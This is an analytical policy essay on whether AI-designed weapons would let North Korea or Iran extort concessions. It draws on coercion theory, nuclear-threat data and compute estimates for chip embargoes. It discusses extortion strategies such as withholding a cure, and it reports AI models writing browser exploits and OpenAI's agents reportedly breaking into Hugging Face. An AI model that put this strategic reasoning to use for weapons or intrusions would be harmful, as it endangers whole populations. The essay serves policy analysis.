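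Destruction has become cheaper over time, as Aschenbrenner says, but the cost per death can fall while the first weapon remains expensive. Nuclear weapons cost very little per person killed, yet a country must spend billions before it has one. A new weapon would help North Korea only if the initial cost were also low.

Automated factories could reduce that cost. If a regime obtained 1,000 capable robots and their number doubled every year, it would have about a million after ten years. A country that began with a million and grew at the same rate would have about a billion by then, so the regime would never catch up and couldn't become dominant. But a million robots might still be enough to build a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, however many the enemy had. The regime would also need metals, electricity and chips for the robots, and its factories would have to go ten years without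 being bombed.

A weapon that suited such a state would work in small numbers, use ordinary materials and need few visible tests. Drone swarms large enough to kill a nation, sensors that expose submarines, and missile shields do not work in small numbers. Fearon doubts that AGI will overturn nuclear deterrence and is more worried that it will enable more people to make biological and chemical weapons, and perhaps radiological or nuclear ones. Mitre shares the concern about non-experts but warns that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it. As of late 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, though they thought this might reflect only the current state of the technology. A government has more money, land and time than a small group, so it could exploit a cheap new weapon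 sooner. Aschenbrenner's example for North Korea was a disease, which can start small and spread without factories.

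## Whether a threat of mass destruction would win concessions

Even if North Korea created such a disease, threatening to release it might not win concessions, though Aschenbrenner predicts in Situational Awareness that North Korea would use it to blackmail other countries. In 1979 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and Iran had none, yet American threats failed to free the hostages in the US embassy in Tehran.

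### What a threat needs in order to work

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that victims change their behaviour because they expect more violence. The victim therefore has to know what the attacker wants, and sometimes also what the attacker does not want. It must also expect the harm to stop, or never to start, if it complies, because otherwise it has no reason to give anything up.

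The victim also has to believe the threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that people believe some threats at once, while others "are bound to look like bluffs". Nobody doubted Churchill when he said the British would fight on the beaches, because people expect armies to defend their homelands. An enemy could more easily doubt that Britain would go to war over Poland, because that was a matter of policy. A threat to release a plague unless somebody pays is harder still to believe, because carrying it out would gain the regime nothing and could lead to its own destruction.

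An invented example shows how these conditions work together. A regime demands something worth $50 billion and threatens an attack that would cost the target $5 trillion. If *p* is the probability that the regime attacks after a refusal, refusing has an expected cost of *p* × $5 trillion. Yielding is cheaper only if

*p* > $50 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 1 percent.

If yielding would invite ten such demands in all, the price rises to $500 billion and the figure to 10 percent.

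The example converts deaths into money and assumes that the target cares only about average losses. A frightened government might pay even if an attack were much less likely, to avoid any chance of catastrophe. The example also leaves out defences, retaliation, the harm of living under a threat, and what other hostile governments would learn from a payment.

The argument that such a threat would win concessions depends most on the assumption that the regime keeps its word. If the target puts the chance of attack at 3 percent without payment and 2.5 percent with it, paying reduces the risk by only half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25 billion, half of what the regime is asking. A regime known for breaking agreements may therefore fail to extort anything, even from victims who fear it.

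### The record of nuclear threats

Countries with nuclear weapons have had surprisingly little success in getting others to do what they want. This is at odds with the example, which suggests that threats of mass destruction should often succeed because one percent is a low threshold.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have studied this question most closely. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they argued that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest and that using them to punish would have serious consequences for the state that did so. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, tests this on 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened military force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

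Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for threats by other states. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states was no longer statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. The data therefore don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they give no sign that the weapons help.

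Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear weapon can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it intact, and that using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. In their view, a state making a demand rarely has enough at stake to accept those consequences, whereas a state defending its own existence does.

Six of the failures are poor tests. They were threats South Africa made against its neighbours in the 1980s, but it kept its nuclear weapons secret until 1993, so the weapons could not have frightened anyone at the time. Leaving those threats out raises the nuclear states' success rate only to about 23 percent, which doesn't change the overall picture.

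States also choose when to make threats, which could bias the comparison. If nuclear powers made demands only about the most important issues, they would fail more often for that reason alone. But Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states' demands were less often about high-stakes issues, with 51 percent concerning territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* noted that the earlier choice to build nuclear weapons may matter more, because ambitious or endangered states are the most likely to make it.

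The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that this state would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one. He also criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on the blog Duck of Minerva. Some of the data seemed to show that weaker states make more effective threats, which he took as a sign that the data set was faulty.

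But Kroenig's data also have a problem, because he counts victories in crises whether or not anyone made a demand. Higgins et al. reanalysed his cases in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result depended heavily on how he had classified them and which statistical model he had used. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that such disagreements are unsurprising, because nuclear crises don't all work the same way.

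The dispute matters less for North Korea than it seems. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, nuclear weapons do little to help it win concessions, and if Kroenig is right, the advantage in a confrontation with the United States goes to the Americans, who have more weapons. Kroenig's theory is more worrying for South Korea and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to protect both.

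Neither data set is limited to explicit or implied nuclear threats. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) identifies only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with a nuclear threat. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat to the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba, and a Soviet threat that brought China back to border talks in 1969. Thirty percent is a respectable success rate, but with only ten cases, one more success or failure would change it a good deal.

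All ten threats came from the United States, the Soviet Union or India. None came from a small, isolated dictatorship, so the record does not directly test Aschenbrenner's prediction.

Downes and Glaser do offer one reason for concern about new weapons. Governments usually consider an opponent's arsenal before they enter a crisis, and those that expect to give in tend to stay out. Those that enter anyway are determined, so threats against them often fail. Threats with a surprise weapon may work better, because the target had no chance to avoid the confrontation. A weapon that AI had secretly helped to design might be one example. Japan in 1945 is the clearest, but the Japanese had already seen what the bomb did to a city, and they were losing the war. The Soviet nuclear threat to Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis was also a surprise, but the two countries very probably withdrew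 for other reasons.

### Powell's model of a confrontation with a small nuclear state

Schelling argued that even when carrying out a threat would be suicidal, a state can threaten to raise the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. In what strategists call brinkmanship, two governments in a crisis move troops and put forces on alert, each hoping the other gives in before something goes wrong.

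Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, applied this idea to the United States and a small nuclear state. He defined a state's resolve, *R*, as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the cost of backing down, and *d* the cost of the disaster. Standing firm at a risk *r* is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* on average, while backing down is worth −*s*. Setting the two equal gives

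*R* = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + *d*).

The 1 percent in the invented example is the target's resolve. If the target prevails, it only keeps what it has (*w* = 0). Backing down costs it $50 billion, and the disaster costs it $5 trillion.

The regime's resolve, meaning the highest risk of its own destruction it would accept, depends on what it wants. Suppose it would lose 5,000 points, on an arbitrary scale, if it were destroyed. If it is demanding tribute, it might gain 50 points by winning and lose 10 in prestige by backing down. Its resolve is then 60 ÷ 5,050, or about 1.2 percent. If it is fighting to avoid overthrow, it might lose 4,000 points by backing down and would only keep what it has by winning, so its resolve is 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80 percent. With the same weapon, the regime will run about 67 times as much risk to survive as to win tribute.

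Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which both sides bid by accepting risk, and both face the level of risk at which the loser drops out. A state that knows it will lose has no reason to bid, so there is no crisis if both sides know which is more resolute. This is why he expects even a small nuclear arsenal to deter the United States from trying to overthrow the regime that has it.

Extortion is much less predictable. With a resolve of about 1 percent on each side, neither government could be confident that the other would give in first, and in Powell's model, crises occur only under this kind of uncertainty. Each side may continue because it expects the other to stop. But the risk they actually run is usually well below the most each side would accept. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

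Powell also defines "rogue state" more usefully than most politicians do, as a state that is more determined to prevail than an ordinary one and therefore willing to run greater risks. He sees little evidence that any regime is literally undeterrable, meaning that it would prefer suffering massive retaliation to backing down. In his model, a regime benefits when the United States believes it is a rogue, because Washington becomes less willing to confront it. American officials who describe a dictator as reckless may therefore be improving his bargaining position.

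If vaccines or missile defences prevented 90 percent of the damage in the invented example, the target's loss would fall to $500 billion and its resolve would rise from 1 to 10 percent. The regime would be more likely to give in, but the target would also push harder. Powell finds that against a highly resolute opponent, this added pressure can make an attack more likely until the defences are almost perfect. That is a concern for proposals to replace restrictions with resilience, although a country could avoid the problem by not becoming more aggressive once it feels safer.

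### North Korea's bargaining record

North Korea has been much better at deterring attacks than at winning concessions, and it could deter them even before it had nuclear weapons. When the United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, North Korea had not tested a nuclear bomb, but its artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. Its nuclear weapons have since strengthened that deterrent, though we can't tell how often they have prevented an attack that artillery alone would not have.

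North Korea's threats have mostly been defensive as well. Downes and Glaser classify its nuclear threats against the United States in 2013, 2016 and 2017 as attempts to deter rather than compel.

North Korea has gained some concessions from its weapons programme. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze the Yongbyon reactor in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors, which were never finished. In 2007 it agreed to disable its nuclear facilities in return for more fuel, and the next year the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. American aid between 1995 and 2008 came to about $1.3 billion, but more than half was food. South Korea gave more, largely to improve relations.

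North Korea received these payments in return for limiting a weapons programme, not by threatening to destroy a city unless it was paid. A government that pays for a freeze can see whether the reactor is running. North Korea might seek similar payments for halting an AI-assisted biological weapons programme, but the paying government would have trouble checking that a laboratory had stopped work.

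A larger arsenal has not clearly won North Korea larger concessions. In 2017 it tested a thermonuclear device and missiles that could reach the United States. President Trump met Kim Jong Un the following year and suspended some military exercises with South Korea, which Kim could reasonably count as a success. But the tests led the UN Security Council to ban most of North Korea's exports. At Hanoi in 2019, Kim offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the main sanctions, and Trump refused.

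North Korea's most valuable recent gains have come from trade. It sold ammunition to Russia and later sent troops to fight on Russia's side, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

The record therefore gives little support to the idea that a poor country can sustain itself through nuclear extortion. But it covers only one country, whose leaders may have been cautious because they were still building their arsenal. They might demand more if they had a weapon that was easier to use without starting a nuclear war.

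### Proving that the weapon exists

When North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, instruments around the world recorded the explosion. The test was good evidence that the country could make a bomb, and it didn't help anyone stop one. An engineered disease or a cyberweapon is harder to demonstrate, because a sample of the germ would let foreign scientists start work on a vaccine, and an attack that exposes a software flaw lets the software's owner repair it.

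Any dictator could claim without proof that AI had designed a plague for him, and as models improve, such claims will become more plausible whether or not they are true. In the invented example, suppose the target thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the weapon exists and a 4 percent chance that the regime would use it if it did. The chance of an attack is then 0.8 percent, which is below the 1 percent needed to make yielding the better choice. A convincing demonstration would raise the chance to 4 percent, well above that threshold. But if the demonstration also allowed the target to make a vaccine that cut its losses from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, the threshold would rise to 5 percent, and refusing would still be the better choice.

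Whether the threat works depends a lot on how quickly the target can respond. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved a fully tested vaccine that December. A disease can do enormous damage in eleven months, so demonstrating the weapon would not immediately make it harmless. AI might help defenders respond faster, but it might also let the regime design several diseases and reveal only one. Keeping undisclosed weapons in reserve is probably the best solution to the regime's problem, but the weapons programme would have to succeed several times.

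### Threats from an attacker who stays hidden

A regime that wants a ransom can't stay fully anonymous, because its victim must know whom to pay and believe that whoever makes the demand controls the weapon. Anonymous messages after a mysterious outbreak could come from impostors.

A regime could deny causing an outbreak while its diplomats hinted that such outbreaks would stop if sanctions were lifted. The victim might understand the threat but lack the evidence to persuade its allies to act. North Korea has carried out deniable violence before. The South Korean warship Cheonan sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors. International investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo, and North Korea denied it. South Korea did not strike back, but it cut off most trade with the North. Deniability seems to have protected North Korea from a military response without winning it any concessions.

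An attacker would also take a risk by relying on the victim's doubts about who was responsible for a million deaths. A government can retaliate without the proof a court would demand, especially if the suspected country has just benefited from the attack.

### Germs that spread back, and a cure held by one side

The danger to the regime's own people also makes its threat less believable, but how much less depends on what else the regime fears. The risk of an epidemic at home adds little deterrence if the regime already expects nuclear retaliation to destroy it, but may be the main deterrent if the regime hopes to stay anonymous and escape punishment.

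Contagion also means that complying with the threat would do little to keep a country safe. If Japan complied but South Korea refused, and North Korea then released the disease in South Korea, it would probably spread to Japan anyway. An outbreak would also endanger China, North Korea's neighbour and most important trading partner, so the threat would give even the regime's friends a reason to turn against it.

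Aschenbrenner mentions a way round these problems, which is to develop a cure and withhold it from the enemy. The regime could then protect its own population and offer the cure to any country that complied. This comes much closer to meeting Schelling's conditions, because the victim would know the demand, already be suffering the harm, and have something definite to gain by complying.

But the plan would have serious weaknesses. By the time the cure became valuable, the regime would already have committed mass murder, and its victims would have as much reason to retaliate as to negotiate. The first customer could also analyse the cure and share it with everyone else, so the regime might be able to sell it only once. The plan would therefore suit a single enormous demand, such as the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea, better than it would provide a steady income.

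Situational Awareness also describes a weapon that spreads silently and then kills "on command". Such a weapon, if possible, would be nearly ideal for extortion, because the attacker could infect people first and decide later whether to kill them. But the attacker would still have to prove the threat was real, and telling the victims that they were infected would prompt laboratories around the world to look for the germ. A regime can prove that it has nuclear weapons without disarming itself. Engineered diseases seem better suited to killing than to bargaining, unless their owner can also keep control of a cure or hold other weapons in reserve.

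### A regime that is about to fall

This reasoning assumes that rulers want to survive and expect to if they hold back. A regime facing imminent overthrow may have nothing left to lose. In Powell's formula, as backing down becomes nearly as bad for the regime as disaster, its resolve approaches 100 percent. This is the best argument against relying on the regime's caution.

Even so, rulers in that position have not always used the weapons they had. Germany had thousands of tonnes of nerve agents in 1945, but Hitler did not use them on the battlefield even as Soviet troops fought their way into Berlin. Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons repeatedly in Syria, but he fled to Moscow in December 2024 without launching a final chemical attack. Hitler, unlike Assad, had nowhere to go, though his subordinates could still hope to survive the defeat.

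These examples are only mildly reassuring. Chemical weapons would not have saved either regime, and a contagious disease might look more useful to a ruler who wanted revenge. AI could also reduce the number of people needed to prepare an attack, leaving fewer who might refuse to carry it out.

A desperate regime is unlikely to demand tribute. It is more likely to threaten to release the weapon to stop an invasion, and its enemies would have good reason to believe the threat. They could reduce the danger by leaving the ruler a way out, or by not trying to overthrow him. An embargo could also reduce it if it kept him from getting the weapon. But North Korea already has dozens of nuclear warheads it could use as a last resort, so a new disease would add less to the danger there than in a country without nuclear weapons.

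### Shielding an attack on a neighbour

Supporters of restrictions can also reply that the restrictions would be justified even if extortion failed, because a regime could still use weapons of mass destruction to keep the United States out of a local war, which was the Bush administration's main fear.

Powell's model gives this fear some support. In it, the more resolute the United States believes a small nuclear state to be, the less likely it is to intervene and the more likely that state is to resist an intervention. Russia's nuclear weapons seem to have had a similar effect in Ukraine, where NATO countries have sent large quantities of arms but have not sent their armies to fight.

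Korea offers weaker evidence. In November 2010, after two nuclear tests, North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. South Korea returned fire but did not go further. Yet North Korea had sent commandos to kill South Korea's president in 1968 and bombed a South Korean airliner in 1987, long before it had a nuclear weapon. Its artillery and its alliance with China already gave it some protection, and it has not tried to conquer the South again since acquiring nuclear weapons.

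A new AI-designed weapon would therefore add little to North Korea's deterrent. It could make a much larger difference to Iran, whose lack of nuclear weapons left it open to American and Israeli attack in 2026. If Iran's leaders had been able to threaten a deadly epidemic in return, the United States might have hesitated. They would not have needed to prove that the weapon worked, because even a modest chance of losing a million people is a strong reason not to start a war. Iran could also have given its regional allies more help with less fear of being attacked for it. That is a more realistic danger than a demand for $50 billion, and it would give the United States and Israel a reason to strike before the weapon was ready.

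## How much computing power the threat requires and how long denial lasts

A chip embargo can prevent these dangers only if the regime needs more chips than it can get. It needs a huge number to train its own frontier model or to run millions of copies of a model as a research workforce, but very few to consult one copy of a model that someone else trained.

### Three uses of the same chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Epoch puts xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but calls that estimate speculative. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that speed, repeating GPT-4's training in 90 days would take about 6,800 H100s, and repeating Grok 4's would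 take about 160,000. At $25,000 each, 160,000 H100s would cost about $4 billion.

Running one copy of a finished model takes far less. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion numerical parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so four have enough room for the model and its working memory. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter would fit on a single server with eight H100s. Small models need even less, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, those that fit on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

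Running one copy is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at its 32-step simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An embargo can't keep a government from getting the few chips it needs to run an AI adviser.

A research workforce needs many more chips, though how many is less certain. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses, and Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time, so a token costs it about 44 billion operations. Suppose an H100 spends 10 percent of its top speed on useful work, because moving data around slows it down, and each artificial researcher produces 50 tokens a second. One H100 could then support

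0.10 × 990 trillion ÷ (44 billion × 50) = 45 researchers.

These 45 would share one set of weights, which can serve many conversations at once. A million researchers would need about 22,000 H100s, or 220,000 if the model used ten times as many parameters per token. These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, since long documents slow a model down and better software speeds it up.

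Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a much smaller workforce of 10,000 copies of one AI researcher. On the same assumptions, this would take between 220 and 2,200 H100s. An embargo that held North Korea to a few hundred chips would rule out Aschenbrenner's millions of AI scientists but still allow several thousand. How much these could achieve would depend on how many experiments the regime's laboratories could carry out.

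A shortage of chips hurts a regime's workforce of artificial researchers most, because the regime can't compensate for the missing chips. It can download or steal a powerful model instead of training one, or train the same model on fewer chips by taking longer. But half as many chips can run only half as many artificial researchers.

The regime also can't count on computing power becoming cheap to rent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more to rent than several years ago because demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

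### What the 95 percent correlation shows

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that computing power and test scores correlate at over 95 percent, and their chart gives 96.5 percent. If they are right, a state with few chips should have weak AI. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), one of the two works they cite, shows how researchers calculate this kind of figure. The team, which included Hendrycks, collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the scores into one measure of general ability, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. The rest lay in particular strengths and weaknesses, which might matter more to a weapons programme.

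The researchers were testing whether supposed measures of AI safety merely track general ability or the computing power used to train a model. They could estimate training compute for 21 of the 26 models. They used a rank correlation, which compares the models' order by compute with their order by score. It equals 100 percent if every model that used more compute also scored higher.

A very high rank correlation still leaves room for exceptions. Suppose one of 21 models ranks eight places higher than its compute predicts, and pushes eight others down by one place each. To find the correlation, a statistician squares each model's displacement and adds up the squares, which gives 8² + 8 × 1² = 72:

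1 − (6 × 72) ÷ (21 × (21² − 1)) ≈ 95 percent.

The correlation across all 21 models would be very strong, but it would give a very poor estimate of how much compute that one model needed, and a hostile state needs only one good model that takes little compute.

The relationship also weakens when the models come from different years, because later developers have better methods. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth of the training compute of the original GPT-4, which scored 126. Among thirteen models in Epoch's table, released between March 2023 and January 2026, the rank correlation between compute and score is about 20 percent. Thirteen models are too few to overturn the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, whose chart covers a thousandfold range of compute, but they do show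 that a state's chip count at one date isn't enough to predict what it could train a few years later.

The correlation describes developers who trained their own models, so it is nearly irrelevant to a state that copies one. A government that downloads Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gets a model whose score of 148 comes from training done on Moonshot's chips. The government's own chips determine how many copies it can run and how long it must wait when a hard problem needs a lot of computation.

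### Specialised models

Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of specialised models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, which they think could significantly help a bioweapons programme. They note that the protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth or less of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. One H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could perform that many operations in about three days.

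No export control on chips could prevent that. But AlphaFold needed data as well as compute. Its developers trained it on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and a weapons programme would need comparable data about the property it wanted to predict. A regime may find such data harder to get than chips, particularly if governments and journals restrict access to it. Pilz and colleagues also expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

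### Why denial wears off but the lead can last

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how abilities spread. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training, *f*ₕ the function that turns money into operations, and *f*ₐ the function that turns operations into performance. The performance *p* of the finished AI model is then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ, so the same money buys more performance every year. Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" to mean that more people can afford any given level of performance, and "performance effect" to mean that everyone can get more performance for what they already spend.

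They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller one and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. But by the time the individual can train such a model, the large company has a better one. A government that restricts compute can therefore expect a hostile state to acquire any fixed ability eventually, but to remain behind the leader.

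The cost of training an image recognition model to recognise 93 percent of the pictures in a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. This fits the separate estimates for chips and algorithms that Pilz and colleagues report. The performance of AI chips for their price doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year, while better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, equivalent to 2.5-fold a year. Together, these reduce the cost about 3.6-fold a year.

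An effective embargo blocks only the first of these improvements. A regime under embargo cannot get newer chips, but it can still read about better algorithms or copy them from published code.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. They then explain why all three assumptions are false. AI companies' spending rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leading companies increasingly keep their best methods secret. Both trends widen the leader's advantage. Published or stolen weights narrow it, because a follower can use the finished model immediately.

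The leader's advantage can also disappear when extra performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add almost nothing. Advice to a weapons laboratory may have a similar limit. Once a model can give the staff every answer they are able to use, the regime would gain little from a better one.

### What 750 chips could train

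Consider a state that controls 750 H100s, roughly the amount of computing power at which the US remote-access rule starts to require a licence. If it trains a model for 90 days at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, it gets

750 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about nine times as high, and its estimate for Grok 4 is about 216 times as high. Using the original methods, the state would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training and 53 years to repeat Grok 4's. But algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, the time until a 90-day run is enough is

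*t* = ln(target's compute ÷ state's compute) ÷ ln *g*.

| Model to match | Chips | Years if efficiency rises 3-fold a year | Years if it rises 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 750 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 75 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 750 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 75 | 7.0 | 4.3 |

The years run from each model's release. For GPT-4, they have already passed if the state has 750 chips. For Grok 4, they end around mid-2030 or mid-2028.

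The threefold rate has reasonable support. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites research finding that the compute needed to train a language model of equal ability halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold drop each year. The sixfold rate is deliberately fast, to allow for AI speeding up AI research. The rate could also be slower than threefold, because some improvements may work well only on very large clusters.

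The other inputs affect the date less than they seem to, because it depends on their logarithms. If the state ran its chips at 20 percent of top speed instead of 40, it would need only about seven more months of progress at the threefold rate. Halving the doubtful figure for Grok 4 would bring the date forward by about the same amount.

The logarithm also limits what an embargo can achieve. Taking away nine-tenths of the state's chips delays it by about 2.1 years at the threefold rate, or 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, whether it started with 75,000 chips or 750. A cut from 75,000 chips to 7,500 would be much easier to enforce, because 75,000 chips need a very large building and a great deal of electricity. To cut 750 chips to 75, officials would have to find a few dozen servers.

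A regime could also train for longer. Training for a full year instead of 90 days would provide about four times as many operations, equivalent to 1.3 years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. But the run takes nine months longer, so the regime saves only about six months. At the sixfold rate, it saves almost no time compared with waiting for better methods.

Recent experience suggests that the times given for Grok 4 are too long. In January 2026, less than seven months after xAI released Grok 4, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. It scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eighty-sixth of the estimate for Grok 4. On the assumptions above, 750 H100s could perform that many operations in about seven and a half months.

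Better algorithms can't plausibly explain an 86-fold reduction in compute in under seven months. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, or Epoch's speculative estimate may be too high. Moonshot may also have trained partly on answers from other companies' models. Whatever the reason, the compute one developer used for a model is a poor guide to the minimum another would need.

The 750-chip estimate covers only training Kimi K2.5 itself. A developer also needs compute for experiments, failed attempts and preparing data, so 750 chips might not have been enough for North Korea to build the model. Pilz and colleagues emphasise that training a large model is a difficult engineering problem that requires talented researchers. Moonshot had them, but a country starting from scratch could take years longer than the calculation suggests.

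The state would also still be behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled every year. If that continued for five years, the largest training runs would use about a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4's did. They doubt companies can keep this up for long, but even much slower growth would leave a state with 750 chips far behind.

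### How far open-weight models trail

A state that wants only one copy can wait for somebody to publish a suitable model. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. That was slightly more than the three months and about seven points it had found in October 2025.

The four-month lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, and the open model's developer may need longer than that to reach today's frontier. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months can therefore look short just after the frontier has jumped, even though the followers are many points behind.

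In tests of hacking skill published in July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models. Through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, but AISI is less confident in this result because it used few networks. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

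AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The early evidence is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In a later joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of hacking skill. That lag is no shorter than the one AISI found, though the two organisations used different tests.

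The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that CAISI's comparison includes a private test and shows a bigger gap than Epoch's index, on which the lag has mostly stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It also objects that both organisations test models in a simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

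All these estimates are in months, far short of the five years in the table. For advising a weapons laboratory, the publication of a good model matters much more than the regime's ability to train one, and a chip embargo on North Korea does nothing to delay that publication. The lag could grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and it could vanish if somebody stole the weights of a closed model.

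The evidence is much better for hacking and general ability than for biology. AISI says its results allow no conclusions about other abilities. An open model that is four months behind on average could be two years behind in the particular knowledge a biological weapons programme needs, or not behind in it at all.

### When a delay matters

In computer security, a lead of a few months gives software companies time to fix flaws. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to have a further advantage even if progress slows, because they can run many more copies of their AI systems than their opponents can.

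But a better model doesn't help if the repair reaches users too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The open model was months behind the frontier but still fast enough to write the attacks before the fixes arrived. Firefox's makers could reduce this danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, whatever happens to the supply of chips.

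Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article quotes a critic who thinks this argument is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because a technology company with a strong security team, unlike a hospital, can put a new model to work the same day.

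In biology, a lead of months helps defenders much less, since even the COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months. A better model may not help enough either. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that an attacker developed with a weaker one.

An embargo has a better chance against a state trying to keep up with the American military, because the American military's AI keeps improving too. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition even a small performance advantage can bring outsized rewards.

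Delay is worth something even if nobody uses it to build defences, because a regime can't cause a disaster with an ability it doesn't yet have. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, as in the earlier calculation, and a regime with the ability would have a 0.1 percent chance of causing it in any year. Each year of denial would then be worth $10 billion, and four months about $3.3 billion. The regime might also collapse or change its policy in the meantime.

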